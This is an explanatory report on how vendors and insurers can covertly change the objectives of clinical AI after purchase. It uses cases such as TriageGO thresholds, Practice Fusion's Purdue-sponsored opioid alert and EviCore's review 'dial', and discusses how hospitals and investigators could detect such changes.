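# Detecting covert changes of objective in clinical AI after purchase

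## What a vendor can change after a hospital has bought a clinical AI

Clinical AI is software that scores, sorts, advises on or writes about patients. Hospitals use it to decide who needs attention first, to warn of complications such as infection, and to turn a consultation into a written note. They mostly buy it from outside companies, which keep retraining models, changing settings and rewriting instructions for as long as the contract runs. These vendors usually have good reasons, since a medical model tends to lose accuracy as patients and medical practice change.

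The same access lets a vendor change what the software is for. A system's objective is whatever people tune it to achieve, whether through training, a threshold, a prompt, a rule or the targets they set for the staff who use it. A hospital might buy a triage model to find the sickest patients, and the vendor might later retune it to empty the waiting room faster without telling the hospital. A covert objective change is a change to a deployed system's objective that the vendor does not disclose to the buyer.

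### A triage model and an AI scribe

Emergency departments sort arriving patients into five levels of acuity, from 1 for the sickest to 5 for the least sick. A nurse chooses the level, and two nurses sometimes disagree about the same patient, as Scott Levin remarks in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022). Levin helped develop TriageGO, a tool that recommends a level to the nurse.

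*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes software that takes in a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and how they arrived. From these it computes three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. It then uses cutoffs to recommend a triage level. Patients with a high enough probability of either of the first two outcomes get level 1 or 2, and the rest get 3, 4 or 5 based on their probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and accepts or overrides it. Patients at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast-track area, while those at level 3 tend to wait longest.

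The vendor controls several parts of the tool. In its 2023 white paper, *TriageGO System Helps Johns Hopkins ED by Assigning 56% More Patients*, Beckman Coulter printed a diagram of the model but withheld the cutoff values "for proprietary reasons". The company also charted a "targeted acuity distribution", the share of patients that the tool should place at each level, and said that nurses' reasons for overriding a recommendation are used to improve the model. Radiometer now sells the tool. Both companies belong to Danaher, but the handover shows that control of a product can pass to another firm after hospitals have installed it.

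The white paper does not say whose computers run TriageGO. Two other projects show possible arrangements, both using Nebula, a cloud platform that belongs to the medical records company Epic Systems. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a model that predicts discharge dates, which ran on Nebula every hour and sent the results back to the hospital's patient list. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* describes a screening tool for opioid misuse, in which Nebula requested a score from a model on Databricks, a separate cloud service, and raised an alert if the score met a cutoff. A change on either Nebula or Databricks would alter which patients set off the alert, but the clinician would see the same box on the screen.

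An AI scribe has a longer chain of parts. A phone or microphone in the room records the consultation, and speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, receives the transcript, a prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) and usually a template that fixes the note's headings. The model drafts a note covering the history, examination, assessment and plan, sometimes with suggested billing codes. The clinician edits the draft and signs it. The scribe's vendor usually runs the service on cloud servers and rents the language model from another company. The hospital can adjust templates and some preferences. The vendor edits the prompt, and the language model's maker can replace the model that both the hospital and the vendor rely on.

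### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Most prediction models produce a score, and someone must set the threshold at which a score is high enough to act on. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whose scores reach the threshold. False alarms are patients whose scores reach it but who do not have the condition. Lowering the threshold identifies more true cases but also produces more false alarms.

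Every 15 minutes, Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score is not a probability, so a 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the model's second version on 198,494 hospital encounters without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82.4% of the encounters with sepsis and also flagged 19.3% of those without. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so these percentages work out at roughly 4,800 correct flags and 37,000 false ones.

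The appropriate threshold also varies between hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the same version at four health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned it on its own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare needed 37. With thresholds set to catch that share of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. This percentage also depends on whether researchers count patients or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of the patients flagged at a threshold of 25 had sepsis, but that the figure fell to about 4%, or some 24 false alerts for every true one, when the researchers judged each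 score separately. Without local data, a hospital would have no reason to question a threshold that someone had moved by ten points.

Control over the sepsis model is split between Epic and the health systems that use it. Epic fixed the model's architecture, inputs and training settings, while Dutta and colleagues' health system trained it on local records. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that "each organization chooses" the alert threshold. A hospital that wants to know who changed an alert therefore has to establish first who was able to change it.

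### Where an objective can change

The deepest change a vendor can make is to the training label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. Dutta and colleagues compared three official definitions of sepsis on the same encounters. They found that 5,832 cases met Sepsis-3, which is common in research and was the label they had used to train the model, while 2,366 met SEP-1, the basis for US hospital quality reporting. If a vendor retrained the model on the SEP-1 label, its scores would follow the cases on which regulators grade the hospital. Clinicians would still see a number from 0 to 100, but different patients would rise to the top of the list. For language models, the equivalent of the label is the reward, the score that human raters or an automatic grader give to outputs during training. A vendor could reward notes that support a higher bill, and a doctor would see a competent note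 with a slightly different emphasis.

Changing a threshold takes less work, because it needs no retraining. Each alert would look the same as before, so users might notice only a change in the number of alerts. In TriageGO, a small change to the cutoff between levels 3 and 4 would send more people to the fast track. EviCore, which reviews treatment requests for insurers, adjusted a setting of this kind that insiders called "the dial".

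In an AI scribe, the vendor can change the prompt or the template. Adding one sentence to the prompt, such as an instruction to list every chronic condition that might bear on the visit, changes thousands of notes overnight. The doctor would see a longer assessment section but could not read the instruction that produced it. A template change is more visible because it adds a heading to the note, and an empty field under that heading can lead the doctor to ask the patient a new question.

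Rules applied to a model's output can cancel or redirect it. Wong and colleagues simulated one such rule, which silences further alerts for eight hours after the first. Following Epic's advice, they also discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from the evaluation, depending on the site. Both rules have sensible purposes, but such rules can hide a lot without any change to the model, and users are unlikely to notice an alert that never appears. A vendor can just as easily add a rule that triggers alerts. Practice Fusion, a medical records company, took a drug maker's money to build an alert about pain.

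The underlying language model is the one component that may change without a decision by the scribe's vendor. When the model's supplier releases a new version, notes may become longer or more cautious, or may more often include a diagnosis that the doctor only mentioned. Users would see this as a change of style. A vendor that wanted such a change could choose a replacement model that produced it and describe the switch as maintenance.

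Staff targets can change triage decisions without any change to the software. Beckman Coulter's white paper advises hospitals to share figures on "acuity distribution, agreement rates and reductions in door-to-decision times" with nursing leaders. This is harmless as feedback, but if a manager turned the agreement rate into a target, nurses would have a reason to stop overriding the tool, and their combined decisions would follow the tool's target distribution more closely. Nurses would see the target on a dashboard or in an email, and the model's recommendations for any given patient would not change.

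### Covert change, drift and ordinary updates

Four other events can look like a covert objective change from the ward.

| Event | Does the system change? | Does the hospital know? | Does the objective change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | Often not at first | No |
| Disclosed update | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Accidental regression | Yes | Often not at first | No |
| Change the hospital requested | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
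| Covert objective change | Yes | No | Yes |

Drift is a change in a model's inputs or accuracy that comes from patients, practice or data while the model stays the same. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, sort its causes into three groups: the condition becomes more or less common, the inputs change, or the relation between the two changes. They cite a model that predicted hospital admission from a patient's state on arrival. It relied on breathing rate and how the patient arrived, and its accuracy fell when COVID-19 changed both. New treatment guidelines inside a hospital can have a similar effect.

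Epic made a large, disclosed update to its sepsis model when it replaced the first version, a regression formula, with an ensemble of decision trees. Wong and colleagues kept the old version running in the background at all four study sites and found the new one more accurate at each. Hospitals could choose whether to switch, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

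An accidental regression is an update that unintentionally makes the system worse. Such regressions are easy to cause. Hatherley (2025) points out in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that adding new training data can lower a model's overall accuracy, and that presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

These categories can overlap. Drift is an honest reason to retrain a model, but the vendor can also use the retraining to tune for something else. A vendor may announce "more complete documentation" in a release note without saying that it measured completeness by the billing codes a clinical note could support. It has then disclosed the update but not the change of objective. A hospital's finance department may also have requested a change that its doctors don't know about, which is a problem with the hospital's governance, not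 a deception by the vendor.

### The traces to expect

After a shift toward throughput, more borderline patients should receive low-acuity levels or early discharge recommendations, while the obviously sick would get the same treatment as before. TriageGO's openly advertised effect illustrates the pattern. Levin and colleagues found that after three emergency departments adopted it, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, level 3 shrank from 48.8% to 39.7%, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. A covert retuning would probably produce smaller changes in the same direction.

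A shift toward billing would appear in coding intensity, which is the number of diagnoses and the level of service that a hospital bills for comparable patients. Notes would list more conditions and describe more complex decisions, without a matching rise in tests, prescriptions or follow-up visits. A shift toward data capture would appear as questions and fields not needed for the patient's care, recordings that the vendor keeps longer, or new transfers of data out of the hospital.

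In all of these cases, the changes shift outputs in one direction. Accidental changes more often improve some outputs and worsen others. This difference is only a rough guide, because a bug can also shift outputs in one direction, and a better model may correctly do the same for many patients.

### Update opacity

Even an honest vendor has difficulty telling users about changes. Hatherley named this problem "update opacity", meaning that experts who inspect a model cannot explain why the current version gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. Explanation tools do not help much because they explain only the current version. Documentation does not help much either, because developers often fail to revise it after an update.

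In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) treat vendor updates as a problem of how much users can realistically take in. Clinicians learn from experience when to trust a system. If the vendor changes it without telling them, their experience is with an older version and no longer justifies their trust. But if the vendor reports every change, the few important ones are hard to spot, and busy staff stop reading the notices.

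Their example is a stroke triage system. After a hospital network upgrades the firmware on its CT scanners, the provider retrains the model on recent cases and recalibrates its decision threshold. Overall accuracy improves slightly, and the update stays within the limits the provider set out for regulators. But the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and its recommendations in borderline cases switch more often between treatment on site and transfer. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know about the update keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to a specialist centre. The provider can show that the system complied with its approval, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew how the system's behaviour had changed.

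Ferrario and Hatherley propose to disclose by threshold. The provider represents the system at time t as a list of measurements m(t), covering such things as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. It then computes a distance Δ between the measurements at deployment and those after each update, and it informs users whenever

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε,

where ε marks the smallest change that could plausibly disrupt their reliance. Because the comparison always runs back to deployment at t₀, a series of small steps in one direction will eventually cross the line.

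The proposal suits a provider acting in good faith but is weaker against a covert change of objective, because the provider has considerable influence over the measurements, the distance and ε. If billing levels are not among the measurements, a scribe could raise them indefinitely without triggering a notice. Ferrario and Hatherley do make the provider answerable for each update it classes as too small to disclose, which at least leaves a record for a later reviewer.

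### Three questions

A nurse who notices that the triage tool now sends more elderly patients elsewhere has evidence that something has changed, but accusing the vendor requires much more evidence. The rest of the inquiry depends on three questions.

Detecting a covert change of objective requires establishing whether the outputs changed, whether the vendor caused the change, and what purpose it serves. To establish that outputs changed, someone must compare them for the same cases, or for cases similar enough that differences between patients do not explain the change. Establishing that the vendor caused it usually depends on records of versions and settings that the vendor holds, because drift, a setting the hospital changed, or a language model supplier's new release could also be the cause. The purpose can be hard to infer from the effects. In the stroke example, the provider changed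 the model to correct for new scanners, but a provider that wanted to move patients out of a crowded hospital could have shipped an update with much the same effects.

A hospital may profit from a covert change to an AI it has bought. Levin and colleagues compared the 180 days before TriageGO's arrival with the 180 days after it and found that the three departments' revenue had risen by $15.4 million. They estimated that $12.6 million of this was extra operating margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. Danaher funded the study, two of the study's authors work for a Danaher company and hold royalty rights in the tool, and the financial estimates assume that the tool caused the gain in efficiency. Nobody concealed that gain, and patients benefit from shorter waits. A covert change in billing could similarly enrich a hospital, but at the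 insurer's or patient's expense. The hospital would then hold much of the evidence of the change and have little financial reason to look for it.

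## How a drug company's sales goal entered a medical records system

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors its medical records software for free and made money from advertisers and drug companies. The software ran in the cloud, so new features reached every practice without anyone there installing them. In July 2016, when tens of thousands of clinicians already used the software, the company switched on an alert about pain. Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid painkiller OxyContin, had paid for the alert to sell more opioids, and doctors saw it as ordinary medical guidance.

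This was a covert change of objective, even though Practice Fusion added a new component rather than retuning an old one. Most public information about it comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion admitted was true in return for deferred prosecution. The statement refers to the drug maker only as "Pharma Co. X". Purdue pleaded guilty to its part in the conspiracy later that year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*.

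### The pitch and the contract

A clinical decision support alert is a message in a medical records system that prompts a clinician to consider an action. Drug companies could legally sponsor such alerts in Practice Fusion's software if the alerts followed medical guidelines. When Practice Fusion and the drug maker began talking in 2013, they discussed an alert to help doctors screen patients for a history of substance abuse, but they dropped the idea. Christina Nolan, then the US attorney for Vermont, told VTDigger that the drug maker "was uninterested" in an alert about the risks of opioids.

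By March 2015, Purdue had told Practice Fusion that the average dose of Purdue's leading opioid was falling because doctors had become hesitant. That month, Practice Fusion pitched an alert built around the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours and carry a greater risk of overdose than immediate-release opioids. Practice Fusion proposed targeting patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which earned Purdue less.

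Practice Fusion's staff projected that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 additional patients, between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra opioid revenue, and a return of 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost. The company knew it was unlawful to sell an alert on the basis of such returns, so one employee told colleagues to keep the figure out of the written proposal and to "walk the client through" it instead. Another wrote that the goal was "to sell it as a study".

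The criminal charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2020), which go beyond what Practice Fusion admitted, allege that Purdue's marketers expected a lower return, first estimating it at 2 to 1 and later at 1.31 to 1. Purdue nevertheless paid, drawing equally on the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands.

The contract took effect on March 1, 2016. Purdue agreed to pay $815,100 for work on the alert and $144,600 for an analysis of past records. Both companies promised that the project would follow national evidence-based guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue product. They attached a federal quality measure on pain assessment. A customer who had somehow obtained the contract would have found its terms reassuring, apart from the sponsor's name. The companies were franker in their working notes. A recap of the first design call defined success as more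 prescriptions for Purdue's drugs, and in May a Practice Fusion employee remarked that the client kept returning to "Rx lift", meaning increased prescriptions, as the main objective.

### What the marketers changed and what doctors saw

In January 2016 Purdue's director of eMarketing proposed letting doctors tick a box to record that they had started an extended-release opioid. The director thought this would prompt doctors to reconsider the patient's treatment later. A few days afterwards, a Practice Fusion employee who was not a physician sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option, as the marketers had asked. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer, who had no experience treating pain, approved the change.

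In April, Purdue's staff asked for a menu of treatments taken from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on opioid abuse, with opioids added. The article warned that it was not a guide to treating chronic pain. It also described ways to prevent misuse, such as screening questionnaires and urine tests, but the companies included none of them.

The finished product went live on July 6, 2016, as three linked alerts:

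1. The pain score alert encouraged the clinician to record the patient's pain on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. The questionnaire alert suggested a Brief Pain Inventory, a set of questions about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient. It appeared if the patient had two or more scores of at least 4 within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain.
3. The follow-up alert told the clinician to make a treatment plan. It appeared if the patient had reported pain of at least 4 twice within four months, or had chronic pain and had completed the questionnaire.

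To fill in the plan, the clinician chose from a drop-down menu of ten options in alphabetical order. "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)" was seventh, between non-drug treatments such as physical therapy and an entry for pain that had resolved. The menu named no brand, and the words Purdue's marketers had wanted were in the brackets.

The questions about pain also had commercial value. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Purdue's marketing team had helped choose the questionnaire, and that a Purdue physician's list of concerns about the project included the line "BPI can increase ERO use", where BPI is the Brief Pain Inventory and ERO means extended-release opioids.

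### Comparing the alert's rules with the guideline

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain on March 15, 2016, almost four months before the alert went live. The alert's designers at both companies read the guideline but did not incorporate its recommendations. The alert also differed from the quality measure attached to the contract.

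| Source | What it called for | What the alert did |
|---|---|---|
| CDC guideline | Prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain | Listed opioids on equal footing with other treatments |
| CDC guideline | Start opioid treatment with immediate-release drugs | Offered extended-release drugs even to patients new to opioids |
| CDC guideline | Reserve extended-release drugs for severe, continuous pain, after at least a week of daily immediate-release opioids | Offered them after two pain scores of 4, whatever the patient had taken before |
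| Quality measure | Record a follow-up plan whenever an assessment finds pain | Prompted a plan only for chronic pain or repeated scores of at least 4 |

A doctor or pharmacist could have drawn up most of this table on the day of the launch by recording when each alert appeared and what it offered, then checking it against each condition in the guideline. This would have required no patient data or access to the code, because the menu was on the screen and testing it with a few invented patients would have revealed what triggered the alert. The conditions missing from Practice Fusion's menu all concerned when to hold back from opioids, and leaving them out favored the sponsor. The departure from the quality measure is harder to interpret, because it meant the alert called for fewer treatment plans than the measure did.

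Around the same time, a team at Carolinas Health Care System designed an opioid alert with the opposite priorities. In *Prescription reporting with immediate medication utilization mapping (PRIMUM)*, Seymour, Leas and colleagues (2016) describe how an expert panel chose risk factors for misuse and turned them into five triggers. The team first recorded when the alert would have appeared, without showing it to anyone, and then adjusted its thresholds. Practice Fusion's alert contained no risk factors for misuse.

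The comparison with the guideline would have shown a discrepancy but not the reason for it. Practice Fusion could have answered that the menu only listed options, that doctors made the decisions, and that the guideline was newer than the contract. The pain score and questionnaire alerts would probably have passed the comparison, because the quality measure calls for a standardized pain assessment. A more careful sponsor could have kept the whole product within the guideline and still profited when doctors asked about pain more often.

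The test also worked unusually well here because the alert followed fixed rules. A model trained on data has no list of conditions to compare with a guideline, so a reviewer would have to infer its behavior from many outputs. The case is therefore weak evidence about how easily a reviewer could find a sales goal in such a model.

### Comparing prescribing before and after

By the end of November 2016, the alerts had appeared to 97,000 healthcare providers during 21 million visits. They had appeared about 230 million times by the time Practice Fusion removed them in the spring of 2019.

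At a meeting in December 2016, Practice Fusion staff told Purdue that they saw "a general shift" in prescribing from immediate-release to extended-release opioids, most of all in emergency medicine, orthopedics and pain medicine. They also reported that extended-release opioids had done worst of the treatments they compared, with only 39% of patients recording less pain. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting considered pausing the program, but it continued. The material that Practice Fusion sent for Purdue's legal review left out the commercial objective.

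The company later admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison does not isolate the alerts' effect, because two of the three alerts depended on repeated or chronic pain. Doctors with many such patients would have seen more alerts and might have prescribed more opioids anyway. Prosecutors attributed tens of thousands of extra prescriptions to the alerts, but they derived that number from the same difference in rates.

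A later study, *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (Li and Zhou, 2025), provides a better estimate. It used Medicare records to compare 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion before the alert existed with physicians in the same specialties and areas who used other software. It counted claims for long-acting opioids, the category that includes Purdue's extended-release drugs.

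| Average long-acting opioid claims per physician per year | 2013–2015 | 2016–2018 | 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Users of other software | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Opioid prescribing fell in both groups as regulators and public opinion turned against the drugs. A typical practice that compared its own figures before and after July 2016 would have seen a drop of about 15% and probably felt reassured. The alert's effect is visible only when that drop is compared with the steeper fall among other doctors. After adjusting for patients, location and lasting differences between physicians, Li and Zhou estimated that while the alert ran, Practice Fusion's users made 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims than they otherwise would have. In the three years after its removal, the increase was 11.6%, which they attribute largely to habits doctors had formed.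 Claims for short-acting opioids did not rise significantly.

Doctors were not randomly assigned to Practice Fusion, and Li and Zhou knew which doctors had adopted the software but not which had seen the alert. Still, the two groups had followed similar trends before the alert, which makes the estimate much more credible than the admitted difference in rates.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the two companies presented a poster about the alert at a public symposium. They reported that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, but did not include an analysis of the prescriptions doctors actually wrote. A doctor who saw the poster could reasonably have concluded that the alert reduced opioid use.

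Comparing the rules with the guideline was the better test in this case because it could have flagged the menu on the first day. A reliable comparison of prescribing needed years of data and an outside group of doctors, which no single practice had.

### How investigators found the scheme

The Practice Fusion case can be traced to a lawsuit over a death that did not involve the company. According to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, a man sued his late wife's doctor in 2014 for failing to order a brain scan. Her electronic record showed that the doctor had ordered one, but nobody had carried it out. Owen Foster, the federal attorney defending the clinic, suspected its records software, made by eClinicalWorks. His suspicion led to a fraud case, which eClinicalWorks settled for $155 million in 2017. Foster's office then began looking at other vendors, and a civil fraud investigation of Practice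 Fusion led to criminal charges against the company.

Foster and a colleague spent two years investigating the kickback scheme itself, starting in August 2018, according to The Commons' *You have to be as vigilant as ever*. Allscripts, which had bought Practice Fusion, reported a grand jury subpoena in March 2019, according to the law firm Bricker Graydon's *EHR vendor Practice Fusion agrees to $145 million settlement*. The alert disappeared that spring. The timing suggests that the investigation prompted its removal, though the company gave no reason in its admissions.

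How prosecutors first learned of Purdue's payment is still unclear. According to Medical Xpress (2020), Nolan said investigators in her office had discovered the case but did not say how. Prictor (2022) notes in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* that whistleblowers started at least two of four similar cases against software vendors, so an insider is a plausible source.

None of these accounts mentions a customer who noticed. One dermatologist who had used the software for five years did not recall seeing such an alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). Li and Zhou think doctors probably did not detect the manipulation, because fewer than 1 in 200 changed software vendor in a given year. The low switching rate is weak evidence, since a doctor who disliked an alert could ignore it more easily than move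 a whole practice's records.

Investigators learned from the companies' emails what the alert was for, but that evidence was at risk. A former Practice Fusion sales executive pleaded guilty to attempted obstruction after deleting hundreds of relevant files from a company laptop.

Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* divides this into about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, under a law against kickbacks in federally funded care, and $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil settlements also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts and claims that the company had obtained certification for its software by deception, so the total does not measure the harm done by the pain alert. The company did not admit to any of this additional conduct. The agreement required an independent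 organization to approve every sponsored alert before its release. Prosecutors later alleged that the company had breached its oversight obligations, and the Department of Justice announced that the two sides had resolved that dispute.

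## How insurers adjusted thresholds and staff targets in utilization review

Purdue's marketers needed a new alert to build their sales goal into Practice Fusion's software. Companies that review treatment requests for US health insurers can change results more easily, by moving a threshold or giving staff a new target. Neither change alters the software's scores or forecasts, so someone who tested only the model would not detect it.

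Under prior authorization, a doctor must get an insurer's approval before giving certain care. The doctor's office sends the diagnosis and supporting records, and the insurer or its contractor judges whether the care is medically necessary, a process called utilization review. If the insurer denies the request, the patient can appeal, pay for the care or go without it. Insurers say the process curbs needless treatment and overbilling by doctors.

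Much of the public evidence comes from Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the federal Medicare program for older Americans. The government pays these plans a set amount per member, so a plan makes more money when its members use less care. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the plans received more than 46 million coverage requests in 2022 and denied about 7.4% of them in full or in part. Patients appealed fewer than one in ten denials.

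When an insurer hires a contractor, the insurer is the buyer and the contractor is the vendor. Patients and their doctors are not parties to the contract, and neither company has to tell them how the software selects requests for closer review.

### EviCore's dial

EviCore, owned by the insurer Cigna, reviews requests for more than 100 insurers, covering about 100 million people. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated the company and described an algorithm that some insiders call "the dial". The algorithm uses data entered by the doctor's office to estimate how likely a request is to be approved. If the estimate is high enough, the algorithm approves the request at once. Otherwise, EviCore's nurses and doctors compare the request with the company's medical guidelines, and only a doctor can deny it.

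Five former employees said that EviCore can change how many requests go to these reviewers. The company can send only requests that score below 75% if it wants fewer denials, or everything below 95% if it wants more.

As a hypothetical example of the effect, suppose EviCore receives 1,000 requests, the scores are accurate, and reviewers apply the same standards wherever the threshold is set.

| Score | Requests | Average chance of approval | Denials if staff review them all |
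|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 75% to 95% | 300 | 85% | 45 |
| Above 95% | 600 | 98% | 12 |

With the threshold at 75%, the algorithm approves 900 requests and staff review the other 100, denying 50. With the threshold at 95%, the algorithm approves 600 and staff review the other 400, denying 95. The denial rate rises from 5% to 9.5%, although the requests' scores are unchanged and the algorithm denies none of them.

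An auditor who examined only the reviewers' decisions could wrongly conclude that the reviewers had become more lenient, because they denied half of the cases they saw under the lower threshold and only 24% under the higher one.

The example leaves open whether the 45 extra denials are mistakes. Some might stop tests the patients did not need, and a former EviCore account executive said people notice gray areas an algorithm misses. Doctors also disagree about such cases. In late 2021 John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio man, became short of breath, and a scan showed that his heart was pumping poorly. EviCore twice turned down his doctor's request to examine his arteries with a catheter, then approved a cheaper stress test. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after that test. Of the four cardiology experts ProPublica consulted, three thought the catheter examination appropriate and one would not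 have recommended it. ProPublica does not report how the algorithm scored Cupp's request, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a lower threshold would have led to its approval.

### Who wanted the threshold moved

EviCore promises insurers that they will save $3 in medical and other costs for every $1 they spend on its services. Some insurers pay it a flat rate. Others sign a "risk contract", under which EviCore takes responsibility for paying claims. If an insurer had been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore brought spending below that amount, it would keep the difference or share it with the insurer. An extra denial can therefore directly increase EviCore's income. Under a flat rate the incentive is less direct, but EviCore still has to show savings to keep the client.

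Several former employees said that EviCore adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge when it was not saving enough to prove its value. If their account is accurate, EviCore covertly changed the algorithm's objective to protect its contracts.

Insurers also asked for changes. A former employee who worked with data said that Aetna and Cigna had requested "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to reviewers. Aetna did not directly answer ProPublica's question about these plans, and Cigna did not respond to it. When doctors or employers complained about denials, insurers could ask EviCore to be less strict, and it would approve more requests. As the buyers, the insurers knew about these changes, but a patient with a denial letter could not tell whether an insurer had requested a change or EviCore had made it on its own.

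Reviewers could also become stricter without any change to the threshold. A former employee in EviCore's radiation oncology program recalled executives asking staff to watch the guidelines more closely for a particular client because "we're not showing savings". Gail Miller, a doctor who worked for EviCore, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, often on requests outside her specialty.

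A Cigna spokesperson replied that EviCore used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and reduce paperwork. The company said it interprets its guidelines the same way for every client, which contradicts the oncology employee's account. It also said that the teams that develop algorithms and deal with clients "operate separately" from the reviewers. Apart from the claim about guidelines, the reply could be true even if the threshold moved, since in the invented example the algorithm only approves requests and the reviewers don't need to know where the threshold is.

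### How good the evidence is

Almost everyone ProPublica interviewed asked for anonymity because they still worked in the industry. Former employees from different parts of the business gave similar accounts, which makes the mechanism credible. The reporters also had internal documents and company data. But they did not publish a dated log of threshold settings, so outsiders cannot check when EviCore moved the threshold, for which client or by how much.

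The available denial rates do not show whether thresholds changed. In a 2019 presentation to Vermont's Medicaid program, which covers people on low incomes, EviCore reported a denial rate for heart imaging of almost 15% in one quarter and 6.1% in another. A changed threshold could explain the difference, but so could a different mix of requests. Denial rates also leave out patients whose doctors never made a request. Cardiology requests fell by 38% in a little over a year, which an EviCore executive would call the "sentinel effect", meaning that doctors make fewer inappropriate requests when they know someone is checking. Doctors say the process also discourages legitimate requests. Vermont's Medicaid program said it did not believe that EviCore had made unfair or unsound recommendations.

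In Arkansas, which requires denial rates to be published, EviCore has turned down almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021. ProPublica compared this with a rate of about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022, but the comparison is weak because the two figures cover different services. EviCore specializes in expensive procedures such as advanced imaging and cancer treatment, while the Medicare Advantage figure covers every service that needs prior authorization. The patients and insurers probably differ too. A like-for-like comparison might show that EviCore was unusually strict, but it could not show that anyone had changed the threshold.

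CVS, which owns Aetna, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that EviCore handled more than 60% of its prior authorization volume in a given year, and that EviCore's denial rates remained stable from 2019 to 2022. These figures count against the idea that EviCore steadily tightened the threshold for everyone. However, brief adjustments might not show up in annual figures, and EviCore may have treated other clients differently.

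A similar system at UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group, is better documented. In March 2021 a company committee considered an "auto authorization model" that sorted requested procedures into "auto approved" and "force pended", meaning held for human review. The sorting took into account how often the company already denied a service, the potential for fraud and waste, and how much the company could save by approving automatically instead of paying reviewers. In April the committee learned that the model had sped up reviews and raised the denial rate in early tests. According to the minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against treatment that the original reviews had missed. In May the committee tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to move some rules from automatic decision to human review.

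CVS also tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" of hospital and other inpatient admissions, and found that it approved too many requests that the company thought should be denied. UnitedHealthcare and CVS were choosing objectives for their own systems, so no vendor was deceiving a buyer, but their records show that insurers measure how an approval model affects denials before deciding how to use it.

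### naviHealth's staff target

naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for UnitedHealthcare and other Medicare Advantage insurers. A UnitedHealth Group subsidiary bought it in May 2020. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation. It forecasts how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will receive and what help they will need afterwards.

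UnitedHealth Group described how staff use nH Predict's forecast in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and in sworn statements filed with it. About 1,500 care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays and use the forecast to help choose when to check whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. On that date, a coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors and the only staff who can end coverage. The company says that coordinators use their own judgement to schedule reviews, and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

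In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that UnitedHealth had given staff a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict forecast. Senate investigators obtained an nH Predict document that forecast a 16.6-day stay for one patient, and 1% of that is about four hours.

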